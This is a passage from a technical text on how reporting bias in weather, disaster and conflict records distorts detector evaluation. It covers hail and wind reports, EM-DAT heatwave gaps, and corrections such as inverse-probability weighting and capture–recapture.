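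The method has two stages, each using a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few hidden variables and then reconstructs it from them. The first network summarises the physical event from the proxies and background information, such as the type of disaster and the county's population and income, without using the recorded losses. The second network keeps this summary fixed and uses the recorded losses to give each county a score for reporting bias. The researchers then match each high-scoring county with low-scoring counties that had a similar physical event, and treat the difference in recorded losses as the bias.

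In tests on artificial data, they added a known bias and tried to recover it. With 10,000 cases, the estimates were between about 1.0 and 1.2 for a bias of 1, and between 7.9 and 9.2 for a bias of 10. They also added biases to data from two social experiments, on health insurance and job training. There the estimates were 1.5 to 1.9 for a bias of 1, and 6.5 to 7.8 for a bias of 10. The method can distinguish large biases from small ones, but it tends to underestimate the large ones.

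The SHELDUS study covers property damage from floods, tornadoes, wildfires and hurricanes between 2016 and 2023. According to the paper's text, floods had the largest average reporting bias, followed by tornadoes, while the chart's caption puts wildfires first. The researchers note that a large bias for floods agrees with earlier work on loss databases, but the ranking remains uncertain because nobody knows the true losses.

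The measure is also a problem because it averages the absolute differences between matched counties, so positive and negative differences do not cancel out. Even if every county reported its losses perfectly, chance differences would produce an apparent bias, which would be largest for the disasters whose damage varies most. Damage that satellites miss could have the same effect.

The method is also limited for testing detectors because it adjusts the size of recorded losses but does not add disasters missing from the database. A tester could adapt the idea by using satellite images to look for unrecorded floods, provided the detector did not use the same images.

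### Learning from positive and unlabelled cases

Positive-unlabelled learning, introduced earlier, has the same identification problem, because few labels may mean few events or little reporting.

Elkan and Noto (2008) proposed a correction for labels that are missing at random. A classifier trained on such labels gives the probability of an event multiplied by a constant c, the chance that an event receives a label. To estimate c, the tester needs cases that are certainly events, whether or not they have records. If radar data establish that a group of storms dropped hail, and 30% of those storms have a record, c is 0.3. The tester can then divide the classifier's output by 0.3.

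When labels are missing selectively, c has to vary from case to case. Bekker and Davis call this varying probability the propensity score, which corresponds to the reporting probability r. In the earlier example of storms over towns and open country, a classifier trained on the records would learn hail probabilities of 0.45 for the towns and 0.15 for the country. Dividing these by the reporting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 gives the correct value, 0.5, for both. Dividing both by the average reporting probability of 0.6 gives 0.75 for the towns and 0.25 for the country, so the classifier would still rate hail as more likely in towns.

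### Weighting each record

A tester can use the same reporting probabilities, r, to correct a score without retraining anything. They weight each record by 1/r, so a record from a place where people report 30% of events counts as 3.33 events. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

In the two-detector example, weighting makes both the 450 records from well-covered places (r = 0.9) and the 150 from poorly covered ones (r = 0.3) count as 500 events. Detector A flagged 360 records in the first group and 60 in the second, which become 400 + 200 = 600 events, so its recall is 0.60. Detector B flagged 270 and 105, which become 300 + 350 = 650, so its recall is 0.65. These are the true values, and B is again the better detector. Dividing the same totals by each detector's number of alarms also recovers its true precision.

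The correction depends on knowing r. The next table keeps r at 0.9 in well-covered places and varies the value the tester assumes for poorly covered ones.

| Assumed r in poorly covered places | Recall of A | Recall of B | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

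If the tester assumes 0.5 instead of 0.3, A again scores higher on both measures. As the assumed value rises, A overtakes B on precision at only 0.33 and on recall at about 0.45. An estimate that is too low keeps B ahead but makes its lead look larger than it is.

An error in the overall level affects precision but not recall. If the tester assumed 0.45 and 0.15, half the correct values, both recalls would stay correct because the ratio is still three to one. The precision of A would double to 1.5. Precision cannot exceed 1, so this would reveal the mistake, but a smaller error could go unnoticed.

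Weighting also makes a score noisier, because a few records may stand in for many events. The 600 weighted records in the example are about as informative as 450 from a region with even reporting. If people report only 2% of events, each record counts as 50, and one extra report can change the result noticeably. Weighting can't correct for places where nobody reports anything, because they have no records to weight.

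Even the correct average for a region may not be enough, because weights based on population density alone do not remove the bias from event severity. The tester would need a separate r for each level of severity. Time of day could matter in the same way, and Potvin and colleagues leave its effect on tornado reporting for future work.

A tester who is unsure of r can calculate the value at which the ranking changes and check whether the evidence rules it out. For tornadoes, this depends on the part of the reporting curve that the data constrain least. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias* reports similar spatial trends in tornado frequency when the floor is raised from 0.3 to 0.5. In the example, a change of that size is enough to rank the worse detector first, though it may matter little for a map of tornado risk.

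## How uneven weather and disaster records are

Weighting records works only if the tester can estimate well how much reporting varies. In the two-detector example, the worse detector scored higher on recall once events in well-covered places were 1.5 times as likely to have a record as events elsewhere. Storm report counts in neighbouring US counties often differ by much more than that. Some of that difference may arise because some places have more storms. The most useful comparisons are therefore those where the weather can hardly have differed, such as between adjoining counties, or at one forecast office before and after it changed its procedures.

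### Towns, roads and local officials

Hales counted severe thunderstorm reports by county from 1976 to 1983. At the time, "severe" meant hail at least 0.75 inches across, gusts of at least 50 knots (58 mph) or significant wind damage. In the first four years, the densely populated counties around Kansas City and St Louis had 10 to 100 times as many reports per square mile as some nearby rural counties. In the next four, Pulaski County in Arkansas, which contains Little Rock, had 108 reports per 1,000 square miles, while no bordering county had more than 34. Grant County, which is about the same size but has less than 5% of Pulaski's population, had only six.

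The climate can't plausibly vary that much over such short distances. But population may not be the only cause, because Little Rock also had a forecast office, and offices tend to have better spotter networks nearby.

Hail reports depend even more than tornado reports on where people are. On the Great Plains, an observer can often see a tornado from 10 to 20 miles away, but to see hail, someone has to be there during the storm or soon afterwards. Allen and Tippett (2015), in *The Characteristics of United States Hail Reports*, examined 266,282 reports from 1955 to 2014 and found that in the Texas Panhandle they cluster along roads as well as around towns. Reports there increased considerably over the period, and faster along roads than around towns, although most counties had recently lost population. A correction based on the number of residents, like those used for tornadoes, would miss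 this growth. Allen and Tippett suggest that it came from drivers with mobile phones and a growing number of storm chasers.

Storm chasers' contribution is hard to measure. The official records for 1998 to 2014 list them as the source of about 20% of hail reports in parts of the Plains, but staff probably entered many chasers as members of the public or trained spotters. Chasers' share of reports of hail at least three inches across is about four times their share of all hail reports.

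Hail reports also depend on local arrangements. Around Atlanta, county and state officials supplied about half of the reports, a share seen nowhere else in the country, which suggests a local agreement. In southern Texas and along the Gulf Coast, the police supplied 60% to 80% of a fairly small total. If the police in southern Texas stopped sending reports, the database would lose most of its hail reports from that area, though these shares don't measure how much hail went unreported.

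Wind reports are further evidence that local practice matters. Edwards, Allen and Carbin (2018), in *Reliability and Climatological Impacts of Convective Wind Estimations*, mapped who supplied the wind speed estimates in the official records. The mix of sources often changes abruptly at the border between two forecast offices' areas. Storms cross these borders, so the offices must be collecting reports differently.

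### Reports that follow warnings

The National Weather Service began checking its severe weather warnings against reports in 1979. Hales compared the four years ending in 1979 with the next four and found that severe thunderstorm reports had risen by 86%, or more than 10,000. They more than tripled in Ohio but didn't change in Mississippi. Reports rose even though the number of counties warned each year showed no particular trend from 1976 to 1985.

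Other things also changed around 1979, for example in Missouri. Reports rose by 330% in the area covered by the Columbia office and by 62% in the rest of the state. In 1980 the Columbia office began asking police and civil defence agencies for reports after storms. But it had also installed a new radar in December 1977, changed its manager in 1979 and then trained more spotters. Better collection probably explains most of the difference between Columbia and the rest of Missouri, but the figures don't show how much of that improvement was a response to verification.

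The figures from Oklahoma City are more informative. Starting in 1983, this office searched for reports after storms, but it contacted only the counties it had warned. Hales gives the number of recorded events and the measured recall for each year, which is enough to calculate how many of those events fell inside and outside warnings.

| Year | Counties warned | Recorded events inside warnings | Recorded events outside warnings | Measured recall | Measured precision |
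|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 563 | 131 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 1983 | 551 | 364 | 135 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 1984 | 568 | 400 | 109 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 1985 | 543 | 432 | 126 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Between 1982 and 1983, recorded events inside warnings nearly tripled, while those outside hardly changed. A stormier year should have raised both numbers, and better warnings would have moved events from outside warnings to inside them without doubling the total. The searches are therefore the most likely explanation for most of the change, although Hales also attributes some of it to better science and technology.

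If the office's true recall was the same in both years, the searches raised a warned event's chance of being recorded, relative to an unwarned event's, by a factor of about 2.6. This figure comes from one office in one year, so we can infer little from it about the rest of the country. But it is strong evidence that an alarm can affect the ground truth used to judge it.

Searching for reports helps less where few people live. Lincoln County in eastern Colorado received 205 warnings between 1976 and 1979, more than any other county in the country, but only four severe events entered the database. Nearly all of the warnings therefore counted as false alarms. Hales saw signs of too many warnings in the area, but he thought many were probably correct. Over the next four years, storm chasers from a government laboratory frequently searched an area east of Denver for reports, and it was the only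 part of eastern Colorado outside Denver with a substantial number.

A single report is enough to verify a warning, and Bunkers, Fleegel and colleagues, in *Observations of Hail–Wind Ratios from Convective Storm Reports across the Continental United States* (2020), worry that some forecast offices stop looking once they have one. If the first report is usually about hail, the database will contain too few wind events, especially in thinly populated areas. They only suppose that offices do this and do not measure how common it is.

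Stopping after the first report would matter most in a test that scores small areas separately. Suppose a radar algorithm correctly flags hail in ten places within a warned county, and the office records only the first. The algorithm gets one hit if the test treats the whole county as one cell, but one hit and nine false alarms if each place has its own cell.

### A new threshold and a growing number of reports

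In January 2010 the National Weather Service raised the threshold for severe hail from 0.75 inches to 1.00 inch nationwide. Offices serving Kansas had been testing the higher value since 2005, and some others had joined by 2009, so the date of the change varies by office.

Allen and Tippett compared the five years before 2010 with the five years after. The number of days with reports of hail between 0.75 and 1.00 inch fell by more than half, which is unsurprising because hail that small no longer counted as confirming a warning. But reports of hail of at least 1.00 inch increased sharply, and the area where they were common spread north and east.

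Allen and Tippett doubt that hailstones grew. They suspect that people added between a quarter and half an inch so that the reports would still verify warnings. Longer searches could also explain the larger sizes, without anyone exaggerating. Before 2010, an office that had found 0.75-inch hail had no need to look for anything larger. After 2010, it had reason to keep asking until someone mentioned a one-inch stone. The reports alone don't show whether sizes were inflated or searches lasted longer, but in both cases the recorded sizes depend on the official threshold.

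A tester who compared a hail detector that ran before 2010 with a version that ran afterward could therefore measure higher precision for the later version even if both were equally good. Allen and Tippett advise users to choose a size threshold that differs from the official one, and suggest requiring a photograph of each hailstone next to a ruler or a common object.

The total number of reports has changed far more than the threshold. About three quarters of the hail reports from the 60 years to 2014 date from the last 20 of those years. Reports increased rapidly in the 1990s while the Doppler radar network was being built, probably because better radar coverage made the agency more interested in verifying its warnings. Allen and Tippett also cite their earlier finding that severe hail reports increased tenfold between 1979 and 2012, with little sign that the weather had become more favourable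 to hail.

To remove repeated reports of the same storm, they divided the country into squares 80 km across and counted "hail days", the days on which each square had at least one report. The busiest square had 32 reports a year but only eight hail days. Nationally, hail days showed no trend over the last 25 years of the data, although the number of reports kept rising.

A large change in the weather is therefore unlikely to explain the extra reports. But counting hail days misses any increase in the number of storms within a square on the same day, and it misses all hail in squares where nobody reports it. A flat trend is evidence that hail was recorded steadily, but some hail may still be missing from the records.

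Reports of hail at least three inches across have also stayed fairly constant since 1990. This supports Hales's proposal to score significant events separately, at least when a tester is comparing different years. Separate scoring does less to remove differences between places. Even hail this large is reported more often along Interstate 35 in Oklahoma, probably because more people are there to find it.

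### Nights, weekends and first counts

Bunkers and colleagues reasonably expect under-reporting in thinly populated areas to be worse at night, when most people are asleep. But storm reports are weak evidence of the size of this effect, because the weather also changes with the time of day.

The ratio of hail reports to wind reports is lowest overnight, but it is hard to tell how much of this is reporting bias. Part of the reason could be that hail melts before anyone gets up, whereas a fallen tree is still there in the morning. But separate storms also tend to merge into lines in the evening, and these lines produce more wind and less hail, which would also lower the ratio.

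The time of day at which people report hail has also shifted over the decades, with the peak now earlier on the northern Plains and later in the eastern United States. Changes in who reports may explain some of this, but Allen and Tippett do not separate them from changes in the weather. If a detector appears to perform worse at night, some of its apparent false alarms may be hail that nobody saw.

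Night-time and weekend staffing can also affect how offices handle the reports they do receive. *Comparing Historic Preliminary SPC Tornado Storm Reports to the Final Number of Verified Tornadoes* (Carlson, Brooks and colleagues, 2025), a student research paper, compares preliminary tornado reports with final counts from 2012 to 2024. A colleague told the researchers that some forecasters send out a report immediately, while others wait until a survey team has inspected the damage, so the procedure can depend on who is on shift.

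On average, a day with 20 preliminary reports ended with about 14 confirmed tornadoes. Individual days varied widely:

| Date | Preliminary reports | Confirmed tornadoes |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2011 | 292 | 173 |
| 28 April 2014 | 153 | 57 |
| 15 December 2021 | 72 | 125 |

A tornado with a long path often produces several reports, so the first tornado count on a busy day is usually too high. In December 2021 the first count was too low. A line of storms caused widespread wind damage, and researchers suggest that surveys later attributed some of it to tornadoes.

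A detector tested the next morning could therefore get a very different score from one tested several months later. The study also understates the problem because it leaves out the days when the first count was completely wrong, which are those with no preliminary reports or no confirmed tornadoes.

### Estimated wind speeds

Official records have distinguished measured gusts from estimated ones since 2006. Edwards and colleagues analysed 150,423 severe gusts from 2006 to 2015, of which 135,240 (90%) were estimates. Bunkers and colleagues found the same share for 2006 to 2017. The 98% figure they also mention comes from an earlier study's sample, so 90% better describes the full record.

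Of the gust estimates, 54,229 are exactly 50 knots, the threshold for a severe gust, and only 366 are 51 knots. Nothing in the atmosphere could cause such a drop. Staff probably entered many of the 50-knot values without anyone having estimated the wind at the time. They have to enter a speed when wind damages trees or buildings, and the threshold is a convenient choice.

People who estimate wind speed tend to overestimate it. Edwards and colleagues cite an experiment in which 76 people stood in a wind chamber and judged speeds between 10 and 60 mph. At 60 mph, the average guess was 75 mph. Another group compared reports from windstorms without rain or lightning to readings from nearby instruments. According to Eos' *Humans misread wind speeds skewing a major hazards database*, observers overestimated gusts by about a third on average.

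If every estimate in the official records were 1.25 times too high, 93% of them would describe gusts below the severe threshold. That doesn't mean 93% of the records are false. According to a National Weather Service paper, the chamber produced a steady wind, so the result may not apply to sudden gusts in a thunderstorm. The factor also doesn't apply to speeds that staff assigned after seeing damage. Experience seems to help too, since trained spotters were relatively accurate in the official records, while storm chasers, the general public and the agency's own employees overestimated.

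Estimated gusts reached 65 knots less often than measured ones (6.3% compared with 8.8%), which suggests that exaggeration is not the only problem with the estimates. The large number of entries at exactly 50 knots probably explains much of the difference. For a tester, the most doubtful records are therefore those at the 50-knot threshold, where a small error decides whether an event counts.

Using only measured gusts would avoid errors of judgement, but measurements are also spread unevenly across states. South Carolina has 78 estimated gusts for each measured one, whereas Utah and Nevada have three or four measured gusts for each estimate. Oklahoma has a dense network of weather stations and more measured gusts for its size than any other state. Instruments can also fail in severe storms. McGovern and colleagues show an Oklahoma station that recorded a gust of 151 mph in 2011 before the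 storm wrecked it.

The choice of which wind reports to count can reverse a conclusion as basic as whether severe wind or severe hail is more common. When Bunkers and colleagues counted all wind reports, including many of doubtful gusts, severe wind was more common than severe hail in the eastern United States. When they counted only measured gusts, which left out every gust that missed an instrument, there were 5 to 30 hail reports for every wind report across much of the centre and east of the country.

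### Disasters worldwide

The most widely used global record of disasters is the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT), which a research centre in Belgium launched in 1988. It records deaths, the number of people affected and economic damage. An extreme event is unlikely to appear in it unless somebody counts the harm, and countries vary greatly in their ability to do so.

Teber, Weynants and colleagues (2025), in *Geo-Disasters*, mapped 9,217 climate-related disasters that EM-DAT recorded between 1990 and 2023. They note that reporting is still biased despite the database's strict inclusion criteria, partly because of how local authorities manage information. The number of recorded disasters per year was somewhat lower in the 1990s and stabilised after 2000. As with hail days, this suggests that recording has become steadier, but doesn't show that the database now includes most disasters.

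Half of the mapped disasters are floods and almost a third are storms. Only 446 are episodes of extreme heat or cold, and 395 are droughts. Lower-income countries have fewer recorded heatwaves than expected but more droughts. Teber and colleagues suggest that differences in data, media attention or the perception of disasters may be responsible. They did not compare the mapped records with temperatures, so their study alone cannot show how many heatwaves are missing.

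The records are also imprecise about location. For 4,638 of the disasters, EM-DAT gives only the province or state, which may be hundreds of kilometres across. If a detector flags a flood in one district but the flood happened at the other end of the province, the tester may still count the detection as correct.

Analysts can add errors when they turn place names into maps. An earlier project matched names automatically and placed part of Hurricane Irma's damage in California and Wisconsin, although EM-DAT listed only Florida. Teber and colleagues compared their map with the earlier one for 5,620 disasters included in both. For about half, the two maps overlapped by 90% or less. Most of the disagreements were over disasters for which EM-DAT gives an official code for each affected area, so the new map is likely to be right. These codes are available for most areas affected since 2000, which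 is another reason to prefer recent records.

### Heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa

EM-DAT's clearest gap is in its heatwave records. The climate scientists Luke Harrington and Friederike Otto describe it in Carbon Brief's *Why Africa's heatwaves are a forgotten impact of climate change* (2020). From the start of the twentieth century to 2020, the database listed 83 heatwaves in Europe, with more than 140,000 deaths, but no more than two in sub-Saharan Africa, with 71 deaths.

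Climate differences are very unlikely to explain this gap. Harrington calls sub-Saharan Africa a "literal hotspot for heatwave activity" in the University of Oxford's *Climate concern* (2020). Even if Europe had had ten times as many deadly heatwaves as sub-Saharan Africa, each European one would still have been about four times as likely to enter the database.

Temperature data point to at least one heat disaster that may be missing from the records. From January to April 1992, a large part of southern Africa was more than 3°C hotter than average, but nobody has documented any harm from the heat. The region was also in one of its most widespread droughts, and Harrington and Otto think the drought may have hidden the effects of the heat. If so, the disaster is recorded as a drought, and a tester would count a heat detector's alarm as false but a drought detector's alarm for the same months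 as correct.

Harrington and Otto give two other reasons for the gap. In most rich countries the government reports deaths and losses, but in many poorer ones aid organisations do. These often have little connection to the weather service, so nobody combines the temperature records with the death records. Western research organisations also run most of the global databases and pay more attention to events in their own countries.

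Heat is also harder to identify as a cause of death than a flood. It often kills by making an existing illness worse, so the effect may appear only when someone compares total deaths with the usual number for the season. A country without good death records cannot make that comparison.

EM-DAT does include some African heatwaves. *Characteristics of Heatwaves in Africa* (2021) examines two of them, in Morocco in 2000 and South Africa in 2015–16. Only the Moroccan entry gives an economic cost.

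A tester can't fill the gap by applying a European temperature limit to African weather data. In 2018, a heatwave killed many people in Canada at 34°C, a temperature that would not trigger a warning in the Indian city of Ahmedabad. So few African heat deaths are on record that nobody knows which limits would be right there. If a tester used EM-DAT to score a global heat-warning system, the measured recall would mostly reflect the system's performance in Europe, and almost every alarm in sub-Saharan Africa would count as false.

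### Which biases have shrunk

Several of these records have become more consistent over time. The difference between town and countryside in tornado reports has almost disappeared in part of Kansas, the national number of hail days has been steady since about 1990, and EM-DAT's annual totals have been steady since 2000. Allen and Tippett suggest starting from about 2000 when comparing hail reports with radar or satellite data. A tester who follows this advice avoids most of the growth in reporting but still has to account for the 2010 threshold change.

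Differences in reporting between places have been more persistent. Hail reports still cluster along roads, increasingly so in the Texas Panhandle. EM-DAT still lists few heatwaves from poorer countries, and using only recent years doesn't fix either problem.

The sources of the reports also change over time. Police supplied 31% of estimated wind gusts in 2006 but 16% in 2015. Emergency call centres first appeared as a source in 2012 and supplied 13% by 2015. These groups work in different places and notice different things, so the mix of storms recorded can change even when the national total stays steady.

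## How reporting bias is measured with independent observations and overlapping lists

Comparing towns with countryside, or one decade with another, shows that reporting varies, but not how many events are missing. To measure that, a tester needs a sample of events found without using the database. The fraction of these that the database records gives an estimate of the reporting probability, without a complete list of events.

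This turns the usual test round. The database takes the place of the detector, and the sample serves as ground truth. The earlier formula for measured recall then takes this form, where r is still the reporting probability and s is the probability that an event enters the sample:

share of sampled events with a record = mean r + Cov(r, s) / mean s

Most of the methods below check the database's records against another source, so their results depend heavily on how the events in that source were found. If the source over-represents events that people also tend to report, the database looks more complete than it is. Population models instead infer missing events from patterns in the records.

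### Measuring hail on the ground

For *High-Resolution Hail Observations* (2017), Blair, Laflin and colleagues collected such a sample by driving into storms. Between 2011 and 2015, volunteers in up to seven vehicles measured hailstones on the Great Plains with rulers and calipers. One team measured stones as they fell, before they could melt, and another followed to look for larger ones. The teams sampled 73 storms with hail at least one inch across, the official threshold for severe hail, on 49 days in 12 states.

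*Storm Data* had no hail report for 23 of the 73 storms, or 32%. With so few storms, sampling error alone means the true share for storms of this kind could be anywhere between about 22% and 43%.

The figure also counts a storm as recorded if it has at least one report. During a two-hour storm in rural south-west Oklahoma in May 2011, the crews measured severe hail 247 times, while *Storm Data* had 11 reports, several of them from a radar research group in the field.

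For the 50 storms in both sources, the median size of the largest stone was 2.25 inches according to the crews and 1.75 inches according to *Storm Data*. The crews found the larger stone in 82% of these storms. This is compatible with the suspicion that people exaggerate sizes to reach the one-inch threshold, because someone can overstate the size of the stone they found and still miss the largest one.

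Reports that understate hail size can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Forecasters often change the hail size in a warning when reports come in. Across 132 warnings, the updated sizes were mostly close to those in *Storm Data* but well below the crews' measurements. A tester who used *Storm Data* as ground truth would have judged the forecasts about right, because both came partly from the same reports.

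The crews withheld most of their measurements from the forecast offices to avoid adding to the database they were checking, but they reported tornadoes and extreme hail.

The method's main weakness is the choice of storms. The crews could only go where there were roads, and about 90% of their working days were in May and June. Storm chasers probably follow many of the same storms and report some of them, which would make 32% too low for hailstorms in general. But the Plains are thinly populated, so the share could be lower in the eastern United States.

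### Telephoning people near a storm

A telephone survey can cover more storms than a few vehicles can. From 2006 to 2015, meteorology students asked residents by phone about hail and other storm effects (NSSL, *Severe Hazards Analysis & Verification Experiment (SHAVE) Project*). They made 259,096 calls and collected 54,299 hail reports (Ortega, *An Overview of Hail Detection Techniques Using SHAVE Hail Reports*).

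According to *Evaluating Multi-Radar, Multi-Sensor Products for Surface Hail-Fall Diagnosis* (Ortega, 2018), the students usually called within an hour of the storm. They avoided suggesting a size, and if an answer was vague they asked whether the hail was more like a pea or a softball. If an answer seemed doubtful, they called a neighbour. Ortega selected 389 of these operations and compared the answers with *Storm Data* reports from the same areas and times.

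| Largest hail | Telephone survey | *Storm Data* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,917 | Not recorded |
| Under 1 inch | 7,133 | 685 |
| 1 to under 2 inches | 3,648 | 1,860 |
| 2 inches or more | 486 | 269 |
| Total | 21,184 | 2,814 |

Each call samples a place rather than a storm, so more calls would have increased the survey's totals even if no more hail had fallen. Dividing one column by the other therefore does not give a reporting probability.

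The "no hail" answers greatly affect a detector's score. Ortega scored nine radar products, including one that estimates the size of the largest hailstone, against both sources. When *Storm Data* served as ground truth for severe hail, every product had its highest critical success index with the alarm threshold at zero, which means predicting severe hail everywhere.

This result follows from the counts in the table. About 76% of the *Storm Data* reports describe severe hail, so predicting severe hail every time gives an index of about 0.76. The same strategy gives about 0.20 against the survey, where only a fifth of the answers describe severe hail.

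With the survey as ground truth, the best rule for severe hail flagged places where the radar product estimated stones of at least 30 mm (1.2 inches). This rule had a recall of about 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.18. Its precision, calculated from these figures and the table, was roughly 0.45. If the students had phoned more places at the edges of storms, the survey would have contained more "no hail" answers and the precision would probably have been different.

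The survey can measure how often people see hail without reporting it, but not how much hail falls where nobody lives, because there is nobody to call. Respondents also tended to say when the storm began and ended instead of when the hail did. This rarely left doubt about which storm they meant, because the students mostly worked on isolated storms, but it would matter more on a day with several storms one after another.

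### Photographs of hailstones

A photograph can establish a hailstone's size if it also shows an object of known size. Brimelow and Taylor (2017), in *Verification of the MESH Product over the Canadian Prairies*, used photographs from social media to check hail sizes estimated from eight radars over three summers. Only a small fraction of the photographs were usable, but people had posted so many that a sizeable set remained. The radar product had a small average error and did better than the hail algorithm that Canada's weather service already had.

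This method assumes that the photographed stones are typical of the hail that fell nearby, but people probably photograph large stones more often than small ones. Few people post photographs to show that no hail fell, so photographs can show whether a radar estimates size well where hail fell, but not how often it raises a false alarm. They also require someone with a camera, which makes them a poor way to find hail in sparsely populated areas.

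### Searching for documents about measured events

Another approach is to find events in weather measurements and then search for documents about them. Li, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *CDEP Agent*, did this for droughts that gave way to extreme rain in California between 2021 and 2025. They used a reanalysis, which combines past observations with a weather model to reconstruct conditions everywhere. An event had to meet two conditions:

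- The balance between rainfall and evaporation over three months was unusually dry for the place.
- Within the next three months, rainfall over three days exceeded the local 99th percentile for 1985 to 2014.

This produced 408 events. An AI agent then looked for each one in the US Drought Monitor (an official map of drought conditions), the Storm Events Database and public webpages. It made at most five web searches and opened at most five pages per event. A page counted only if it described the right hazard in the right county and period, and a forecast or warning was not enough.

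| | Record found | No record found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 297 (72.8%) | 111 (27.2%) | 0 |
| Extreme rain | 187 (45.8%) | 160 (39.2%) | 61 (15.0%) |
| Both | 140 (34.3%) | 217 (53.2%) | 51 (12.5%) |

Only six events had a source that explicitly linked the rain to the earlier drought. A database may therefore contain both parts of a compound disaster even though no one recorded them as one event.

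To check the agent, two reviewers searched for records of 40 randomly chosen events. They confirmed every record it had accepted and found two rain records it had missed. If it missed records at the same rate throughout, the share of rain events with a record would be about 51% instead of 46%. If every unresolved case also had a record, the share would be 61%.

Li and colleagues conclude that most of the events they detected go undocumented, but their drought figures are a reason for caution. The Drought Monitor covers every county every week, whether or not anyone reports a problem, yet the agent found no drought record for 27% of the events. Much of that gap probably comes from different definitions of drought. Some of the gap for rain may have a similar cause, because three days of rain can be extreme for a dry place without causing the kind of harm that *Storm Data* covers.

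The study's comparison of recorded and unrecorded events may be more useful than the overall share of events recorded. Each additional day of extreme rain raised the odds of finding a suitable webpage by 40% (95% confidence interval 4% to 88%). Scoring detectors against webpages would therefore favor one that does best on long storms.

As with satellite images, the detector must not use the same measurements as the ground truth. Otherwise, an error in the reanalysis could make both the flood detector and the ground truth show a flood that never happened.

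### Press and military records in Afghanistan

Where no instrument measures the event, a tester may be able to use a second set of records kept for a different purpose. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared international press reports of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with a military database. Soldiers recorded attacks for their own use, so their records depended much less on whether a journalist could reach a witness.

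Weidmann wanted to know whether mobile phones increase violence, for example by helping insurgents coordinate. If phones also help journalists hear about attacks, areas with phone coverage will appear more violent even if they aren't. The military database contained almost all insurgent attacks, so he could check which ones the press had reported.

Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to appear in the news. When Weidmann used only press records, phone coverage seemed to increase violence, but when he used military records, the effect disappeared. In the paper's abstract, however, he attributes the effect only partly to reporting.

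Few countries have a military database that researchers can use, so Weidmann also proposed a test that needs only press records. It assumes that an attack with 20 deaths will make the news with or without phone coverage. If reporting causes the apparent effect of phones, the effect should shrink as the analyst limits the data to deadlier attacks. Weidmann found this pattern in data from an earlier study of Africa by Pierskalla and Hollenbach.

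In a reply, Hollenbach and Pierskalla ran their own version of the test and found no sign of reporting bias. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, review the debate and note that the effect also held in simulations in which up to 25% of events in areas without coverage were missing. This is a mild assumption because, even at 25%, if the press reported every event in covered areas, those events would be only 1.33 times as likely to have a record as events elsewhere, a much smaller gap than many in weather records.

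The severity test can wrongly indicate reporting bias. If phones really help insurgents organise small attacks but make little difference to large ones, the effect would shrink with severity even if reporting were perfect. The comparison with military records avoids this problem, but soldiers may fail to record violence in places they don't patrol.

Two sources can also describe the same attack differently. In an article for Good Authority, Weidmann discusses 1,077 attacks from 2008 and 2009 that appear in both press and military records. Only about half the press locations were within 15 km of the military's GPS position, and errors were larger away from densely populated areas. The casualty counts agreed in about half the cases, and the press did not tend to exaggerate them. If a tester accepted only alarms within 15 km of the press location, about half the alarms raised at exactly the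 right place would count as false.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Often neither source is close to complete. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many events appear on neither. Ecologists developed it to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and later checking how many animals in a second catch have marks.

Let N be the unknown number of events. List 1 records each event with probability p₁ and list 2 with probability p₂. If these chances are the same for every event and the lists are independent, the expected counts are:

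- n₁ = N × p₁ events on list 1
- n₂ = N × p₂ events on list 2
- m = N × p₁ × p₂ events on both

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves N, so the estimate is:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The ratio m/n₂, the share of list 2 that also appears on list 1, estimates how complete list 1 is. Blair and colleagues measured the same ratio when they found 50 of their 73 storms in *Storm Data*.

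Now suppose there are 1,000 events. Half have a 0.9 probability of appearing on each list, and the other half have a 0.3 probability. For any single event, the lists are still independent.

| | Events | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 500 | 450 | 450 | 405 | 5 |
| Poorly covered | 500 | 150 | 150 | 45 | 245 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 450 | 250 |

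Two lists of 600 events each, with 450 in common, give an estimated total of 600 × 600/450 = 800 events. Together the lists contain 750 different events, so a tester would conclude that 50 are missing when 250 are. The estimate is too low because both lists miss mostly the same events, which makes the overlap large and the lists look nearly complete.

The size of the error depends on how the two probabilities vary together:

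estimated total = N × (mean p₁ × mean p₂) / (mean p₁ × mean p₂ + Cov(p₁, p₂))

In the example, both means are 0.6 and the covariance is 0.09, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.36/0.45 = 800. If the lists had opposite strengths, with list 2 recording 30% of the well-covered events and 90% of the others, the overlap would be 270 and the estimate would be 1,333.

If the tester knows which places are well covered, splitting the data by coverage solves the problem. The formula then gives 450 × 450/405 = 500 events for the well-covered places and 150 × 150/45 = 500 for the others. The overlap also gives the correct reporting probabilities, 405/450 = 0.9 and 45/150 = 0.3, which restored the correct order in the earlier two-detector example. Without the split, the tester would assign every event a reporting probability of 0.75, which would leave the worse detector ahead.

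One list may also influence the other. Governments sometimes admit to killing civilians, and Gibilisco and Steinberg, in *Strategic Reporting*, model these admissions as a response to the possibility that a non-governmental organisation (NGO) will investigate. If governments mostly admit to killings an NGO would have found anyway, the two lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. AI incident databases may have a related problem because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the AIID and the OECD's monitor both draw on news reports.

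The tester also has to recognise when two records refer to the same event. In the example, missing half of the matches would reduce the overlap to 225 and double the estimate to 1,600. Missing a fifth of them would reduce the overlap to 360 and give an estimate of exactly 1,000, but only because two errors cancel. Errors of this size are realistic, given how far apart press and military locations were in Afghanistan.

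Small overlaps make the estimate unstable. If two lists of 12 and 10 incidents have three in common, the estimate is 40. One more match would lower it to 30, and one fewer would raise it to 60.

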